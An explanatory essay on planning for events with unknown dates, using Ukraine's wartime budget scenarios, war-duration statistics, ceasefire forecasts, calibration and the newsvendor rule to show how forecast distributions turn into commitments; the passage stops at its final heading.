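# Planning for an event whose date is unknown: point forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

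## What must be decided before the date is known

Governments, armies and firms often have to buy, build, hire or borrow before they know when a war will end, an epidemic will peak or a new technology will arrive. They can plan for one expected date, weight many possible dates by their probability, or write a plan that changes with what happens. Real plans often combine these approaches.

Ukraine's Ministry of Finance has faced a version of this problem every year since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It drafts a budget in September for the year beginning in January, and the largest item, defence, depends on whether the fighting continues. In June 2025 the government approved a three-year plan, the Budget Declaration for 2026–2028, with two scenarios. The main scenario assumed that security would improve markedly in 2026. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s budget declaration projects UAH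 1.8 trillion for defense in 2026*, a report from the state news agency, gives the security and defence spending for that scenario as 1.817 trillion hryvnias (UAH) in 2026, 1.439 trillion in 2027 and 1.384 trillion in 2028. The other scenario assumed that the war would continue. Defence would then need another UAH 750–800 billion in 2026, for a total of about 2.6 trillion, more than a quarter of national output, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GDP growth due to war prolongation to slow down to 2.4%* (2025). The ministry had to write one budget despite a gap of roughly 18 billion dollars between the two scenarios.

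### Forecasts, scenarios and requirements

A *point forecast* gives a single value for an uncertain quantity, such as "The war ends in December 2026." A *distribution over dates* gives the probability that the event will happen in each period, for example (with invented figures) 20% for 2026, 30% for 2027 and 50% for after 2027. Both are claims about when the event will happen.

A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what will happen if a named condition holds. In 2025, for example, Ukraine's Ministry of Economy forecast 2.4% growth for 2026 if the fighting continued, against 4.5% in its main version. A reader can accept both numbers without having an opinion on whether the fighting will continue. A *scenario* is a described course of events that planners use to test a plan or decide its size, and it usually combines several conditional forecasts. The ministry's continued-war scenario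 also had consumer prices rising 9.9% in 2026 instead of 8.6%, and exports recovering more slowly. Scenarios don't always come with probabilities, and Interfax-Ukraine reports none for either version of the 2025 plan.

A *requirement* is the quantity of money, people, supplies or capacity that a plan calls for. A *conditional requirement* is stated separately for each date or state of the world, such as UAH 1.8 trillion if security improves and 2.6 trillion if it does not. Turning a conditional forecast into a conditional requirement takes a policy judgement. In the Ukrainian case, Interfax-Ukraine reported that the extra UAH 750–800 billion would bring defence spending back to its 2025 level, so the requirement for a longer war was roughly what another year like the last one would cost. That is a reasonable place to start, though a war can continue and also get more expensive.

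The remaining terms concern what the planner buys. A *firm commitment* is a purchase or obligation that the buyer cannot cancel if the event comes early, such as an ammunition contract with no break clause. An *option* is a right, paid for in advance, to obtain more later if needed. For example, a buyer might pay a fee to keep a factory's spare production line open. *Lead time* is the delay between deciding to obtain something and having it ready for use. A cash reserve leaves open the choice of what to buy, but it is not quite an option because it does not shorten the wait for a weapon that takes a year to build. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Finance presents 2027 budget* reports that the draft budget puts UAH 264.9 billion of a 4.885 trillion defence total, a little over 5%, into such a reserve fund.

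### What "conditional" can mean

The word covers at least three different things, and plans go wrong when their readers take one for another.

A condition can be tied to a date, as in "If the war lasts through 2027, a further 30 billion dollars." Everyone will know when to check this condition, so on 1 January 2028 the only thing left to argue about is whether the war is over.

A condition can also be a state of the world, with no date attached. In the Second World War, the Allies meant to shift forces to the war against Japan once Germany was defeated, whenever that might be. Somebody has to judge whether such a state has been reached. Germany's surrender left little room for doubt, but many states are vaguer. The Kyiv School of Economics (2025), reviewing Ukraine's 2025 plan that July, summarised its main scenario as an end to the war in 2026. *What are the two scenarios outlined in the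 Budget Declaration for 2026–2028?*, from the Centre for Economic Strategy, a Kyiv think tank, described the same scenario as a significant improvement in security with a gradual fall in defence spending. A ceasefire that left the whole army mobilised along a frozen front would arguably fit the school's description but might not bring the fall in defence spending that the centre described.

A condition can also be the planner's own action, as in "if we fund this, the line will hold". This is a causal claim, and evidence that supports a forecast may not support it. Governments with large ammunition budgets tend to be in long wars, but it doesn't follow that cutting the budget would shorten a war. It is also odd for planners to put a probability on an action they are deciding whether to take.

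The condition in a conditional forecast can be an outside event for one reader and a decision for another. In November 2026 the Ukrainian prime minister, Serhiy Koretsky, said that even if all the confirmed foreign programmes paid out, the country would have 70 billion euros of unfunded needs, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian govt approves revised 2027 draft state budget ahead of second reading*. The lenders decide whether those programmes pay out, while Kyiv can only lobby them. A lender who treats the condition in "if the war continues, Ukraine needs more" as outside its influence overlooks that its lending may affect how long the war continues, though the direction of that effect is disputed.

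Every number in a plan built on a single date is conditional on that date being right, even if the plan doesn't say so. A plan built on a distribution over dates uses calendar conditions and gives each a probability. Scenario plans mostly use states as conditions, as do plans with *triggers*, which are observable values, fixed in advance, at which somebody must take a named action. The case for a particular investment is conditional on the planner's own action. Official documents often combine these kinds of condition. The main scenario in the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Budget Declaration for 2027–2029*, the successor to the 2025 plan, assumes a significant improvement in security "from 2027", which combines a state with a date. If 2027 begins without that improvement, the scenario's numbers for that year no longer apply.

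### Late endings and early arrivals

Suppose a war ministry stocks enough supplies to last until the date it expects the war to end. If the war lasts a year longer, the army has no stores for that year. If it ends a year early, the ministry has a year of surplus, which is expensive but seldom fatal. The more dangerous error is therefore to forecast the end too early.

Suppose a government preparing for a new technology plans to have its inspectors trained, its laws passed and its safeguards tested by a certain date. If the technology arrives five years before that date, the work will be unfinished when people need it, whereas a technology that arrives five years after it would leave the inspectors with less to do than expected. The main danger in this case is therefore that the technology arrives earlier than forecast. Advanced AI, whose arrival date forecasters dispute, is the usual current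 example.

The two planners have to use the same forecast differently. Suppose both have the same median date, with even odds of the event falling before or after it. If the war planner stocks only enough to last until that date, supplies will run short half the time. If the technology planner finishes preparing on that date, the preparations will be too late half the time. The war planner therefore has reason to plan for a later date, and the technology planner for an earlier one. Assuming that the event will take longer than people expect is sound advice for the war planner but very bad advice for the technology planner.

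The opposite error also does harm. Money that Ukraine reserves for a long war is unavailable for peace. The Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2025) noted that the 2026 budget cut the state agency for reconstruction and infrastructure from UAH 45 billion to 28 billion, which would have left the agency short of money if peace had come early. Preparation for a technology can also come too soon and be wasted on a version that nobody builds. The *outbreak* of a war, like the arrival of a technology, is an early-arrival problem, so the division isn't really between wars and technologies. The planner has to work out whether the shortage would be worse if the event came earlier than forecast or later.

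### Why the planner cannot wait

Anything slow to obtain has to be ordered before the date is known. If a weapon takes eighteen months to deliver and the army will need it in December 2027, someone must order it by June 2026. That month, the Ukrainian government approved a plan whose main scenario had the security situation improving from 2027. An official who waited to see whether it improved would find out well after the ordering deadline. Not ordering is also a decision, with the same consequences as acting on a forecast that the army won't need the weapon.

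Governments must start preparing budgets months before they take effect. UNN's *The Ministry of Finance has begun preparing the Budget Declaration for 2027-2029*, from a Ukrainian news agency, traces the ministry's fixed timetable back to the first letters to spending bodies. For 2027, the cabinet sent parliament a draft on 15 September 2026, parliament held the first reading on 28 October, and the cabinet approved a revised text on 27 November. The economic outlook worsened while the budget was being prepared. UNN's *Downgraded GDP growth forecast and €70 billion in unmet needs* reports that officials cut their forecast of 2027 growth by 0.9 percentage points, to 0.4%, after Russian attacks on energy, transport and industry intensified between late July and October and foreign aid came late. In June, the main scenario had put 2027 growth at 4.5%.

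Ukraine's finance minister, Serhiy Marchenko, planned the 2026 budget for a year of war and intended to change it if negotiations succeeded, according to 112.ua's *The government prepares the 2026 budget under war conditions*. Parliament did amend the budget, but to raise security and defence spending by UAH 1.56 trillion, to UAH 4.367 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Parliament approves $38 bln defense budget boost for 2026*. The government meant to finance the increase mainly from a European Union loan.

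The war made the extra spending necessary, but the spending also depended on the loan, so the increase may not all be a forecasting error. Still, OSW judged in December 2025, just after the budget was adopted, that it would most likely need a large upward adjustment. About UAH 1.371 trillion of the increase was for buying and repairing weapons and equipment. An amendment can restore the money within weeks, but it can't make up for the months in which no order was placed.

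### From a conditional forecast to a budget

Even if both figures in the 2025 conditional requirement were exactly right, at UAH 1.8 trillion if security improved and 2.6 trillion if the war went on, the ministry still wouldn't have a budget. If it funds the lower figure and the war continues, it is short by nearly 800 billion. If it funds the higher figure and peace comes, it has taken that much from other uses or borrowed it needlessly. Averaging the two at even odds gives about 2.2 trillion, which is wrong by almost 400 billion in either case. The choice of budget depends on how likely each condition is, how much worse one error is than the other, and who has the authority to decide, none of which a conditional forecast provides.

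In 2025 Finance Minister Marchenko made the choice, saying the ministry had "no other option but to pursue an alternative scenario" in which the war lasted throughout 2026. The Kyiv School of Economics (2025) pointed out that the September draft budget used the pessimistic scenario, although the early-summer declaration had the optimistic one as its baseline, and took this as a sign of cautious planning. The same shift happened in 2026. The June declaration had security improving from 2027, but by early September Marchenko was preparing a budget for a war that continued into 2027, according to UNN's *Finance Minister Marchenko warned of Ukraine’s most difficult budget situation*.

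For two years running, the government did its detailed medium-term planning on one scenario and then funded the other, which it had worked out less fully. The Centre for Economic Strategy described the continued-war version of the 2025 plan as less detailed, with only broad trends. In its summary of the 2026 plan, the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine gives three years of figures for the main scenario and says that in a longer war security and defence expenditure "would need to be revised". The Kyiv School of Economics' *A deficit of 17.7% of GDP and more than half of expenditures* (2026) estimates the revision at another UAH 400–500 billion, or around 3.2 trillion in 2027.

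The draft budget three months later had 4.885 trillion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because state revenue for 2027 was UAH 3.01 trillion in the June plan and 5.648 trillion in the September draft. Most of that difference appears to be European loan money that the June plan left out. Still, a spending body that wanted to know in June what a longer war would mean for its programmes would have learned little from the published scenario.

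In 2025 the Kyiv School of Economics harshly criticised the two-scenario format, attributing it to planning inertia. A more charitable reading is that the declaration was also a commitment to lenders, including the International Monetary Fund, whose own programme for Ukraine has used two scenarios, and that a path back to sustainable debt probably has to include peace. On that reading, the optimistic baseline described where the government hoped to go, and nobody in the ministry took it for a spending plan. That may well be right, but the gap remains, because a document can contain a sensible condition for every scenario and still leave it unclear which one to fund.

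The ministry must still find the money after choosing the condition. It estimated that it would need 52.6 billion dollars in foreign support for 2027, of which 32.6 billion had no expected source, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Finance Minister warns*. By late November the shortfall was the 70 billion euros that Koretsky cited, a broader figure that combined 30 billion for the budget deficit with 40 billion for the direct needs of the armed forces. Marchenko had already warned that the state might postpone payments unrelated to the war, and that shelters and local infrastructure could suffer.

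Conditional plans are meant to fix a flaw in plans built on one date, which give people nothing to do when the date turns out wrong. But they may only replace that problem with others, and the Ukrainian budgets give this suspicion some support. Nobody may have stated a probability or costed a branch, people may argue over whether the named condition has been met, or the funding choices may be much the same as they would have been anyway. Finding out whether conditional plans help means looking at cases where the event came late or early, and asking whether people with a conditional plan got what they needed sooner, or got more of it, than they would have with a single date. It is hard to know what would have happened with a single date, because the same war or epidemic never happens twice with different plans.

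## Estimating when the event will come

Ukraine's two budget scenarios had no reported probabilities. To supply them, a forecaster has to replace the single end date with a probability distribution over dates and revise it for as long as the war continues.

Suppose a war will last 6, 12, 24 or 48 months, with invented probabilities of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. The median length is 12 months, the first point at which the chance that the war is over passes one half. The mean is 0.30 × 6 + 0.30 × 12 + 0.25 × 24 + 0.15 × 48 = 18.6 months. A planner who hears only "about a year" or "about a year and a half" does not learn of the 15% chance of a four-year war, which would do the most harm.

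### Survival, hazard and the remaining wait

The *survival probability* is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next period if it has not happened yet. It equals the probability that the event happens in that period divided by the survival probability at the period's start. For example, if a war has a 70% chance of lasting past month 6 and a 30% chance of ending at month 12, its hazard rate at month 12 is 30/70, or 43%.

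| War still running after | Survival probability | Chance of ending at the next possible date | Expected remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 100% | 30% | 18.6 months |
| Month 6 | 70% | 43% | 18 months |
| Month 12 | 40% | 62.5% | 21 months |
| Month 24 | 15% | 100% | 24 months |

If the war is still running after month 12, two of the four possible end dates are ruled out. The forecaster divides the probabilities of the other two by their 40% total, which gives 62.5% for an end at month 24 and 37.5% for month 48. The expected total length is now 33 months, so the expected remaining wait is 21 months, up from 18.6 on the first day. The forecaster made no error, because the original forecast gave a 40% chance of a war longer than a year.

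If the hazard is constant, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long you have already waited. A war with a 5% chance of ending each month is expected to last another 1/0.05 = 20 months, whether it began today or three years ago. The expected remaining wait gets shorter over time if the hazard is rising, as with a machine part that is wearing out, and longer if the hazard is falling.

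Hazards are comparable only over periods of equal length, and the rows of the table cover periods of different lengths. This is why the invented war looks like an exception, with the chance of ending going up in every row while the wait mostly gets longer. The 62.5% chance for months 12 to 24 covers a full year. Spread evenly over that year, it comes to about 39% per half-year, slightly less than the 43% for the half-year before.

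A group of wars can have a falling hazard even if no single war in it does. Suppose half of all wars have a constant 20% chance of ending each month and the other half have a constant 2% chance. The average hazard in the first month is 11%. After a year, most of the quick wars are over and 92% of the wars still running are slow ones, so the average hazard is down to about 3.4%.

### Choosing the past cases

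The usual starting point for estimating these probabilities is a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the present one. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* reports that Joseph Matveyenko, who earned the top accuracy score over several months of a forecasting tournament, begins with historical data in this way.

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything the forecaster does afterwards. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) gives the example of war. Among all pairs of countries, the yearly rate of war is close to zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Among international crises since 1945, 17% reached full-scale war, and of the crises that began with a violent act, 61% led to serious clashes or worse. An analyst watching troops gather on a border should start from the rates for crises.

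*Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026), by a statistics blogger and self-described amateur, estimated how long the American and Israeli war with Iran, then 74 days old, would last. It used the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data set, a standard list. The median war lasted 139 days and the mean was 408. Of the wars that reached day 74, half lasted beyond day 261, and the middle 80% ended between day 95 and day 1,752.

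The post's percentiles put the median remaining wait for a war to end at 139 days at the outbreak, 187 days at day 74 and 611 days at day 1,141, before it drops to 367 days at day 1,752. So the remaining wait grows in real wars too, at least for the first few years. The last figure rests on very few wars, and the drop may not mean much.

On 4 December 2026, the full-scale war in Ukraine was 1,744 days old, and Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions ahead of peace* on preparations for talks to end it. In May 2022, when the war was 74 days old, a forecaster with the same percentiles would have given it about one chance in ten of lasting that long, and planners routinely insure against less likely events.

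Other lists of wars give different estimates. *How Does It End?*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used Uppsala Conflict Data Program data on wars since 1946. It reported that 26% of wars between states ended within 30 days and another 25% within a year. Those figures imply that the hazard falls steeply, from 26% in the first month to an average of under 4% a month over the next eleven, during which about a third of the remaining wars ended.

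CSIS added that wars lasting longer than a year "extend to over a decade on average", with sporadic clashes. That average can't be right for the wars on the Correlates of War list, since the longest, in Vietnam, lasted 3,734 days, or 10.2 years. The CSIS average must include long stretches of low-level fighting. The Stimson Center's *Ending the War in Ukraine* (2024) nevertheless repeated it as the average for "conventional wars". A finance ministry that used it as the expected length of high-intensity fighting would plan for far too long a period of such fighting.

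McRae (2025), in *Predictions of War Duration*, found that wars fought between 1480 and 1941 fit a constant hazard with a half-life of 1.25 years, so half of the wars still running at any moment end within the next fifteen months, however long they have already lasted. That half-life is more than three times the 139-day median above, but both sources imply that about 7% of wars last beyond day 1,752. The choice of source would therefore change a plan for the first year considerably but barely affect the estimated chance of a fifth year.

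### Predicting length from a war's features

A statistical model of when a war will end can use more than how long the war has already lasted. In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, Bennett and Stam (1996) used hazard analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a war raises or lowers its chance of ending in the next period. Their predictors included strategy, terrain, military capabilities and type of government. The strategic and military variables mattered more than the type of government, while mobilisation and strategic surprise had little effect on average.

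They also found that wars are "not duration dependent", meaning that how long a war has already lasted adds nothing to the prediction once the model accounts for the war's features. The mixture of quick and slow wars described above would produce both this result and the falling hazard in the CSIS figures, though the two seem to conflict. For a planner who knows only how long a war has lasted, its reaching two years is a sign that it is one of the slow ones. A planner who also knows the terrain, the strategies and the balance of forces has much of that information on the first day, and should already have expected a long war.

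How well the model predicts is less clear. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009), Bennett and Stam corrected errors in the accuracy figures they had published in 1996. They noted that duration models had no widely accepted measure of fit, so they introduced one that compares a model's prediction errors with those of a naive model. By that measure, their model still did significantly better. That gives a budget office only limited reassurance, because a model can be more accurate than a naive one and still be off by a year.

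Later researchers changed both the predictors and the shape of the hazard. Long, in *Time Present and Time Past*, returned to the 1996 data and argued that a history of conflict between two states lengthens their wars, because it makes their publics more eager for victory and narrows the settlements their leaders can accept. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, studied 104 wars between states using a log-logistic model, in which the hazard can rise to a peak and then fall. He was testing theories that uncertainty prolongs war and that what the sides learn by fighting comes to matter more than what they knew beforehand. If those theories are right, a forecast made on the first day should lose much of its value as the war goes on, and a planner should expect to replace it.

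### Adjusting for the case in hand

News about the war should shift the probabilities of its possible end dates according to how much more often such news appears before one date than before another. Suppose the invented war is at month 12, and that serious negotiations are open at that point in 60% of wars that end at month 24 but in only 30% of wars that last until month 48. If negotiations are open, the chance of an end at month 24 rises from 62.5% to 77%, and the expected remaining wait falls from 21 months to 17.5. If they aren't, the chance falls to 49% and the wait rises to 24.3 months. The absence of talks is therefore also evidence, though forecasters easily forget to count it.

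The average of the two new waits, weighted by the probability of each piece of news, is 21 months, the same as the estimate before the news. This is always true for a consistent forecaster, so anyone who expects next month's news to move their estimate later should move it later now.

The 60% and the 30% are hard to estimate. The background note to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025) describes talks in Belarus and Turkey in 2022 that stalled, and further meetings in Saudi Arabia in 2025. Given that record, the opening of another round of talks is weaker evidence about a ceasefire in this war than the invented figures would suggest.

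### How forecasts of a Ukraine ceasefire fared

Early expert forecasts of the war's length were mostly ranges. The Dupuy Institute's *So, How Long A War?* (2022), written seven weeks into the invasion, listed three possibilities: an end in May, a war of six months or longer, and a war of at least a year and a half. The last had no upper limit, so it covers what happened. That autumn the political scientist Hein Goemans told the University of Rochester that he expected "at least another year, maybe two". The war did last at least another year, but it also went on longer than two. Both forecasts are hard to score because neither gave a probability for each outcome.

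Crowd forecasts come with probabilities. In March 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's platform Glimt and the forecasting site Metaculus all asked when a ceasefire would take effect. The RAND crowd of 121 people ended at 98% for "Not before 2026", which was correct. On Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, the question *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement to end* (2024) closed with 94% on the correct answer. These final figures are almost worthless as tests because the earlier dates had passed by closing day.

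The crowd's earlier forecasts are a better test. The changes recorded in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) imply that the consensus on 30 April 2025 was 14% for a ceasefire by the end of June, 10% for the third quarter, 14% for the fourth and 62% for no ceasefire before 2026. By 22 August, the probability of no ceasefire before 2026 had risen to 89%.

Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others). A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The April forecast scores 0.19 and the August one 0.02. Spreading the probability evenly over the four answers remaining in April would have scored 0.75.

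The crowd's score is less impressive when compared with those of simpler methods. McRae's fifteen-month half-life, applied on 30 April with no knowledge of the war, gives a 69% chance of no ceasefire before 2026 and a score of 0.13, slightly better than the crowd's. Someone who always answered "not yet" would have scored a perfect zero. One question can't show whether the crowd had skill, and it certainly can't show that the half-life is the better method. The result does suggest that the spring's diplomacy made the crowd somewhat too hopeful.

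Other crowds were also too hopeful, though not absurdly so. At one point in 2025, the 1,764 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* (2024) put the chance at 30%. Manifold's *Will Russia and Ukraine announce a ceasefire with an intended duration*, a question on a play-money prediction market, cited a Metaculus median date of 18 November 2025. That date passed without a ceasefire, which should happen with half of all median dates.

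A planner can get more from a full distribution. In the second half of 2025, Manifold's *When will there be a ceasefire in Ukraine?* put the probability of a ceasefire at 23% before 2026, 55% before July 2026, 71% before 2027, 82% before July 2027 and 90% before 2028. Dividing each increase by the probability of no ceasefire before that half-year gives hazards of 36% to 44% per half-year from 2026 on. The traders were in effect assuming a roughly constant hazard with a half-life of about eight months, close to half of McRae's. They gave a 29% chance that 2026 would end without a ceasefire. If it does, their figures imply a 66% chance of a ceasefire during 2027, before any adjustment for news.

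### Telling a receding date from a biased forecaster

A forecast end date can keep moving back even when the arithmetic is correct, as it did for the invented war, so the movement alone doesn't prove wishful thinking, though that is often the cause. In that example, 60% of wars are over by month 12, after nine months on average, so the original forecast of 18.6 months was too long for them. The other 40% now have an expected length of 33 months. The weighted average of 9 and 33 is still 18.6. People living through a long war see only the upward revisions, because forecasters stop revising once a war ends.

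Readers can check each revision against the forecaster's earlier distribution. At month 12, someone who began with the invented probabilities and has had no news should say "21 more months". Someone who says "six more months" then, and again at month 18, has to point to news that justifies the shorter wait. Readers can't check this way if the forecaster never published a distribution. In November 2026 a Ukrainian negotiator, Davyd Arakhamia, said that the talks could produce a deal before the New Year (Meduza, *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal*, 2026). "Could" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance, so no outcome would prove him wrong.

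If forecasters state probabilities, even one war can reveal serious bias. Suppose an official says each January that there is an 80% chance of peace by December, and three years pass without peace. If those probabilities were sound, the chance of three misses would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the official had said 40% each time, the chance would be 22%, and three misses would not be surprising.

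The fuller check is *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For dates, about half of all events should come before the forecaster's median, and about eight in ten should fall within the 80% intervals. If a forecaster gives calibrated medians for ten separate wars, there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more will end later than their medians. Few people have forecast ten wars, so the evidence usually has to come from their record on other questions. Subject expertise does not replace such a record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, domain experts and forecasters with proven records did about equally well on 38 questions.

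### Few cases, vague endings and no precedent

Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Slantchev had 104 wars, and a planner who wants only large land wars between neighbours that have already lasted two years will have a handful. If three of ten such wars went on for two more years, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 65%. Adding older or less similar wars narrows the interval, but those wars may have little in common with the present one.

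The date also depends on what counts as the end of the war. The RAND question counted a full ceasefire from the day it took effect, even if it soon collapsed. Manifold's *[ACX 2024] Will there be a bilateral cease-fire or peace agreement* required one that had held for 30 days, and Manifold's *Will the Russia 🇷🇺* required a formal treaty or armistice. A full ceasefire that broke down after two weeks would have counted only under the RAND rule. Question writers also find gaps in their rules after publishing a question. In January 2026 Good Judgment Open added a note to one of its questions excluding agreements that depend on later events, such as a referendum.

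These distinctions affect spending because an army may stay mobilised through a ceasefire. Sweijs and Bertolini found in *How Wars End* that only a sixth of wars since 1945 ended with a peace agreement and almost a third with a ceasefire, and that four in ten negotiated peace agreements between 1975 and 2018 broke down. The planner should therefore forecast the date on which the requirement changes, such as the month when soldiers can start going home, even though fewer data exist for that date.

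Some events, such as the arrival of transformative AI, have never happened before. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for such cases, puts the chance of a first success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. Counting 70 years of attempts gives 1.4%, while counting only the last ten gives 8.3%, and the formula does not specify when to start counting. It also leaves out any evidence of progress. A forecaster can model the steps that would have to come first, but their probabilities are also partly a matter of judgement. It is probably best to write down several probability distributions for the date that informed people would defend, and check whether the decision depends on which one is used.

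## Sizing a commitment that must be made now

To check whether a decision depends on which forecast is right, a planner needs a way to turn a forecast into an order. The simplest case is a single firm commitment, in which a war ministry decides today how many months of supplies to buy and can't add to the order later. The invented war from the previous section will last 6, 12, 24 or 48 months, with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%.

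This is the *newsvendor problem* from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions. A newspaper seller buys copies in the morning without knowing how many customers will come, and risks losing sales by buying too few or being left with unsold papers by buying too many. Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

### Whether to order one more month

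Suppose a month of supplies costs 1 (in billions of dollars, say) and is worthless if the war ends before the army uses it. A month without supplies does harm worth 4, but the ministry saves the 1 it would have spent, so the net loss is 3. We can compare orders by counting only the losses from buying too much or too little, because the cost of supplying the whole war is the same for every order.

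*Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, derives the rule by comparing the expected gain and loss from adding one more unit to a planned order. Suppose the ministry plans to order 12 months of supplies. A thirteenth month saves 3 if the war lasts longer than that (a 40% chance) and wastes 1 if the war is over (a 60% chance). The expected gain is 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 and the expected loss is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so the ministry should order the extra month. The same calculation applies to every month up to the twenty-fourth. A twenty-fifth month would be useful only in the 48-month war, so its expected gain is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 against an expected loss of 0.85, and the ministry should stop at 24.

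In general, let *u* be the cost of a missing month, *o* the cost of an unused one, and *F(Q)* the probability that *Q* months of supplies will be enough. Another month is worth ordering as long as *u* × (1 − *F(Q)*) is greater than *o* × *F(Q)*, or equivalently, as long as *F(Q)* is less than *u*/(*u* + *o*), the *critical fraction*. The buyer should choose the smallest order that is at least this likely to be enough. Here the critical fraction is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Twelve months of supplies have a 60% chance of being enough and 24 months have an 85% chance, so the rule also gives 24.

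The expected costs of the possible orders confirm it.

| Months ordered | Expected unused months | Expected missing months | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (shortest war) | 0 | 12.6 | 37.8 |
| 12 (median) | 1.8 | 8.4 | 27.0 |
| 18.6 (mean) | 5.76 | 5.76 | 23.04 |
| 24 (newsvendor rule) | 9.0 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| 48 (longest war) | 29.4 | 0 | 29.4 |

Ordering for the worst case costs more than ordering for the median, even though a missing month costs three times as much as an unused one. The 48-month order leaves months unused in 85% of cases, and usually many of them.

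The median is the right order when a missing month is as bad as an unused one, because the critical fraction is then one half. Since this war has only four possible lengths, 12 months remains the best order as long as a missing month is between about 0.43 and 1.5 times as bad as an unused one. Above 1.5 the best order is 24 months, and above about 5.7 it is 48. A ministry therefore doesn't need to decide whether a shortage is twice or five times as bad as a surplus, because the best order is 24 months in both cases.

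The same reasoning gives a much earlier date for a planner who fears an early arrival. Suppose the four dates are when a new technology might arrive, and each month of being unprepared does three times as much harm as a month of being ready too soon. Preparations should finish at month 6, the first of those dates by which the chance of arrival reaches 25%.

### A single number that is not a forecast

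The newsvendor rule uses the whole distribution but produces a single number, as a plan built on a point forecast would. Here that number is 24 months, which is neither the median nor the mean. It isn't the most likely length either, since wars of 6 and 12 months are each more probable. The ministry orders enough for a 24-month war even though it believes there is a 60% chance that the war will be over within 12 months.

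The ministry's order for two years of supplies was right given what it knew, and by design it leaves supplies over in 60% of cases. But a contractor or newspaper may easily misread the order as a prediction of two more years of war, and a critic may later cite the unused stock as evidence of a bad forecast. A single date is therefore weak grounds for objecting to an order. It matters more whether somebody chose the date by weighing the consequences of error or simply took the date that seemed most likely.

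Planners often use the average because the full problem can be hard to solve. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012) describes replacing uncertain quantities with their expected values as a common approach that makes the solution worse. It also underestimates the cost. A planner who treats the war as certain to last 18.6 months, and orders exactly that, will calculate an error cost of zero, but the true expected cost is 23.04. *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives conditions under which the cost calculated from the average equals the expected cost of the best plan, but those conditions clearly don't hold here.

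### What the distribution is worth, and what certainty would be worth

The *value of the stochastic solution* is the expected cost of planning on the average minus the expected cost of planning on the whole distribution. ("Stochastic" means that the plan allows for chance.) *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (Birge, 1982) examines this measure. Here it is 23.04 − 19.8 = 3.24. Including the price of the supplies that the war requires, the total expected bill for the 18.6-month order is 41.64, so using the distribution saves a little under 8%. That saving is relative to ordering for the mean, which the small chance of a four-year war has already pulled upwards. Relative to ordering for the median, the saving is 7.2.

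The *value of perfect information* is the further saving from knowing the war's length before placing the order. A ministry that knew the length would order the right amount and have no cost of error, so the value is the whole 19.8. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) calls this the most that anyone should spend on gathering information.

Neither value can be negative. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) sets out the proof and uses the result for cargo ships. The planner could always choose the order based on the average, so the best order can't cost more than that one. A planner with perfect information could ignore it and place the same order as before, so having it can't make things worse.

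The ministry can't get perfect information about a war, but partial information can be worth a good deal. Suppose an intelligence service could establish for certain whether the war would be the 48-month one, and nothing else. The ministry would order 48 months if it was and 24 if it wasn't, and its expected cost would fall from 19.8 to 9.0. Knowing only whether the war would be the six-month one would reduce the cost to 14.4. More than half the value of perfect information therefore comes from knowing whether the least likely outcome will happen. An intelligence service that focuses on whether peace will come by the summer is probably working on the less valuable question.

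Patankar, de Queiroz and colleagues (2019), in *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning*, calculated both values for South Sudan. They modelled investment in the country's electricity supply from 2017 to 2037, with a choice between hydroelectric dams, diesel plants and small solar installations. Fighting might damage the generators in each of three later periods. An earlier plan that did not account for conflict had recommended a series of large dams on the White Nile. None was started, and the country spent hundreds of millions of dollars on generators and diesel instead.

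In their model, planning with the full distribution of damage instead of the average saved at most about 4% of the baseline cost. This saving was greatest when the chance of damage in each period was 50% and the cost of going without electricity was moderate. Perfect information was worth up to about 8%, also at a 50% chance of damage. At 90%, damage was so likely that planning with the average led to much the same investments as planning with the distribution, and at 10% the results resembled those with no damage. A full distribution therefore seems to help most when the outcome is highly uncertain, and even then the gain may be modest.

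The model differs from the war ministry's problem in two ways. It concerns whether fighting will damage power stations, not when the fighting will end. It also lets planners change their later investments, so only the first round resembles a single firm order. Patankar and colleagues chose the probabilities subjectively and had no data on how much damage each type of generator would suffer, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

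### Where the rule breaks down

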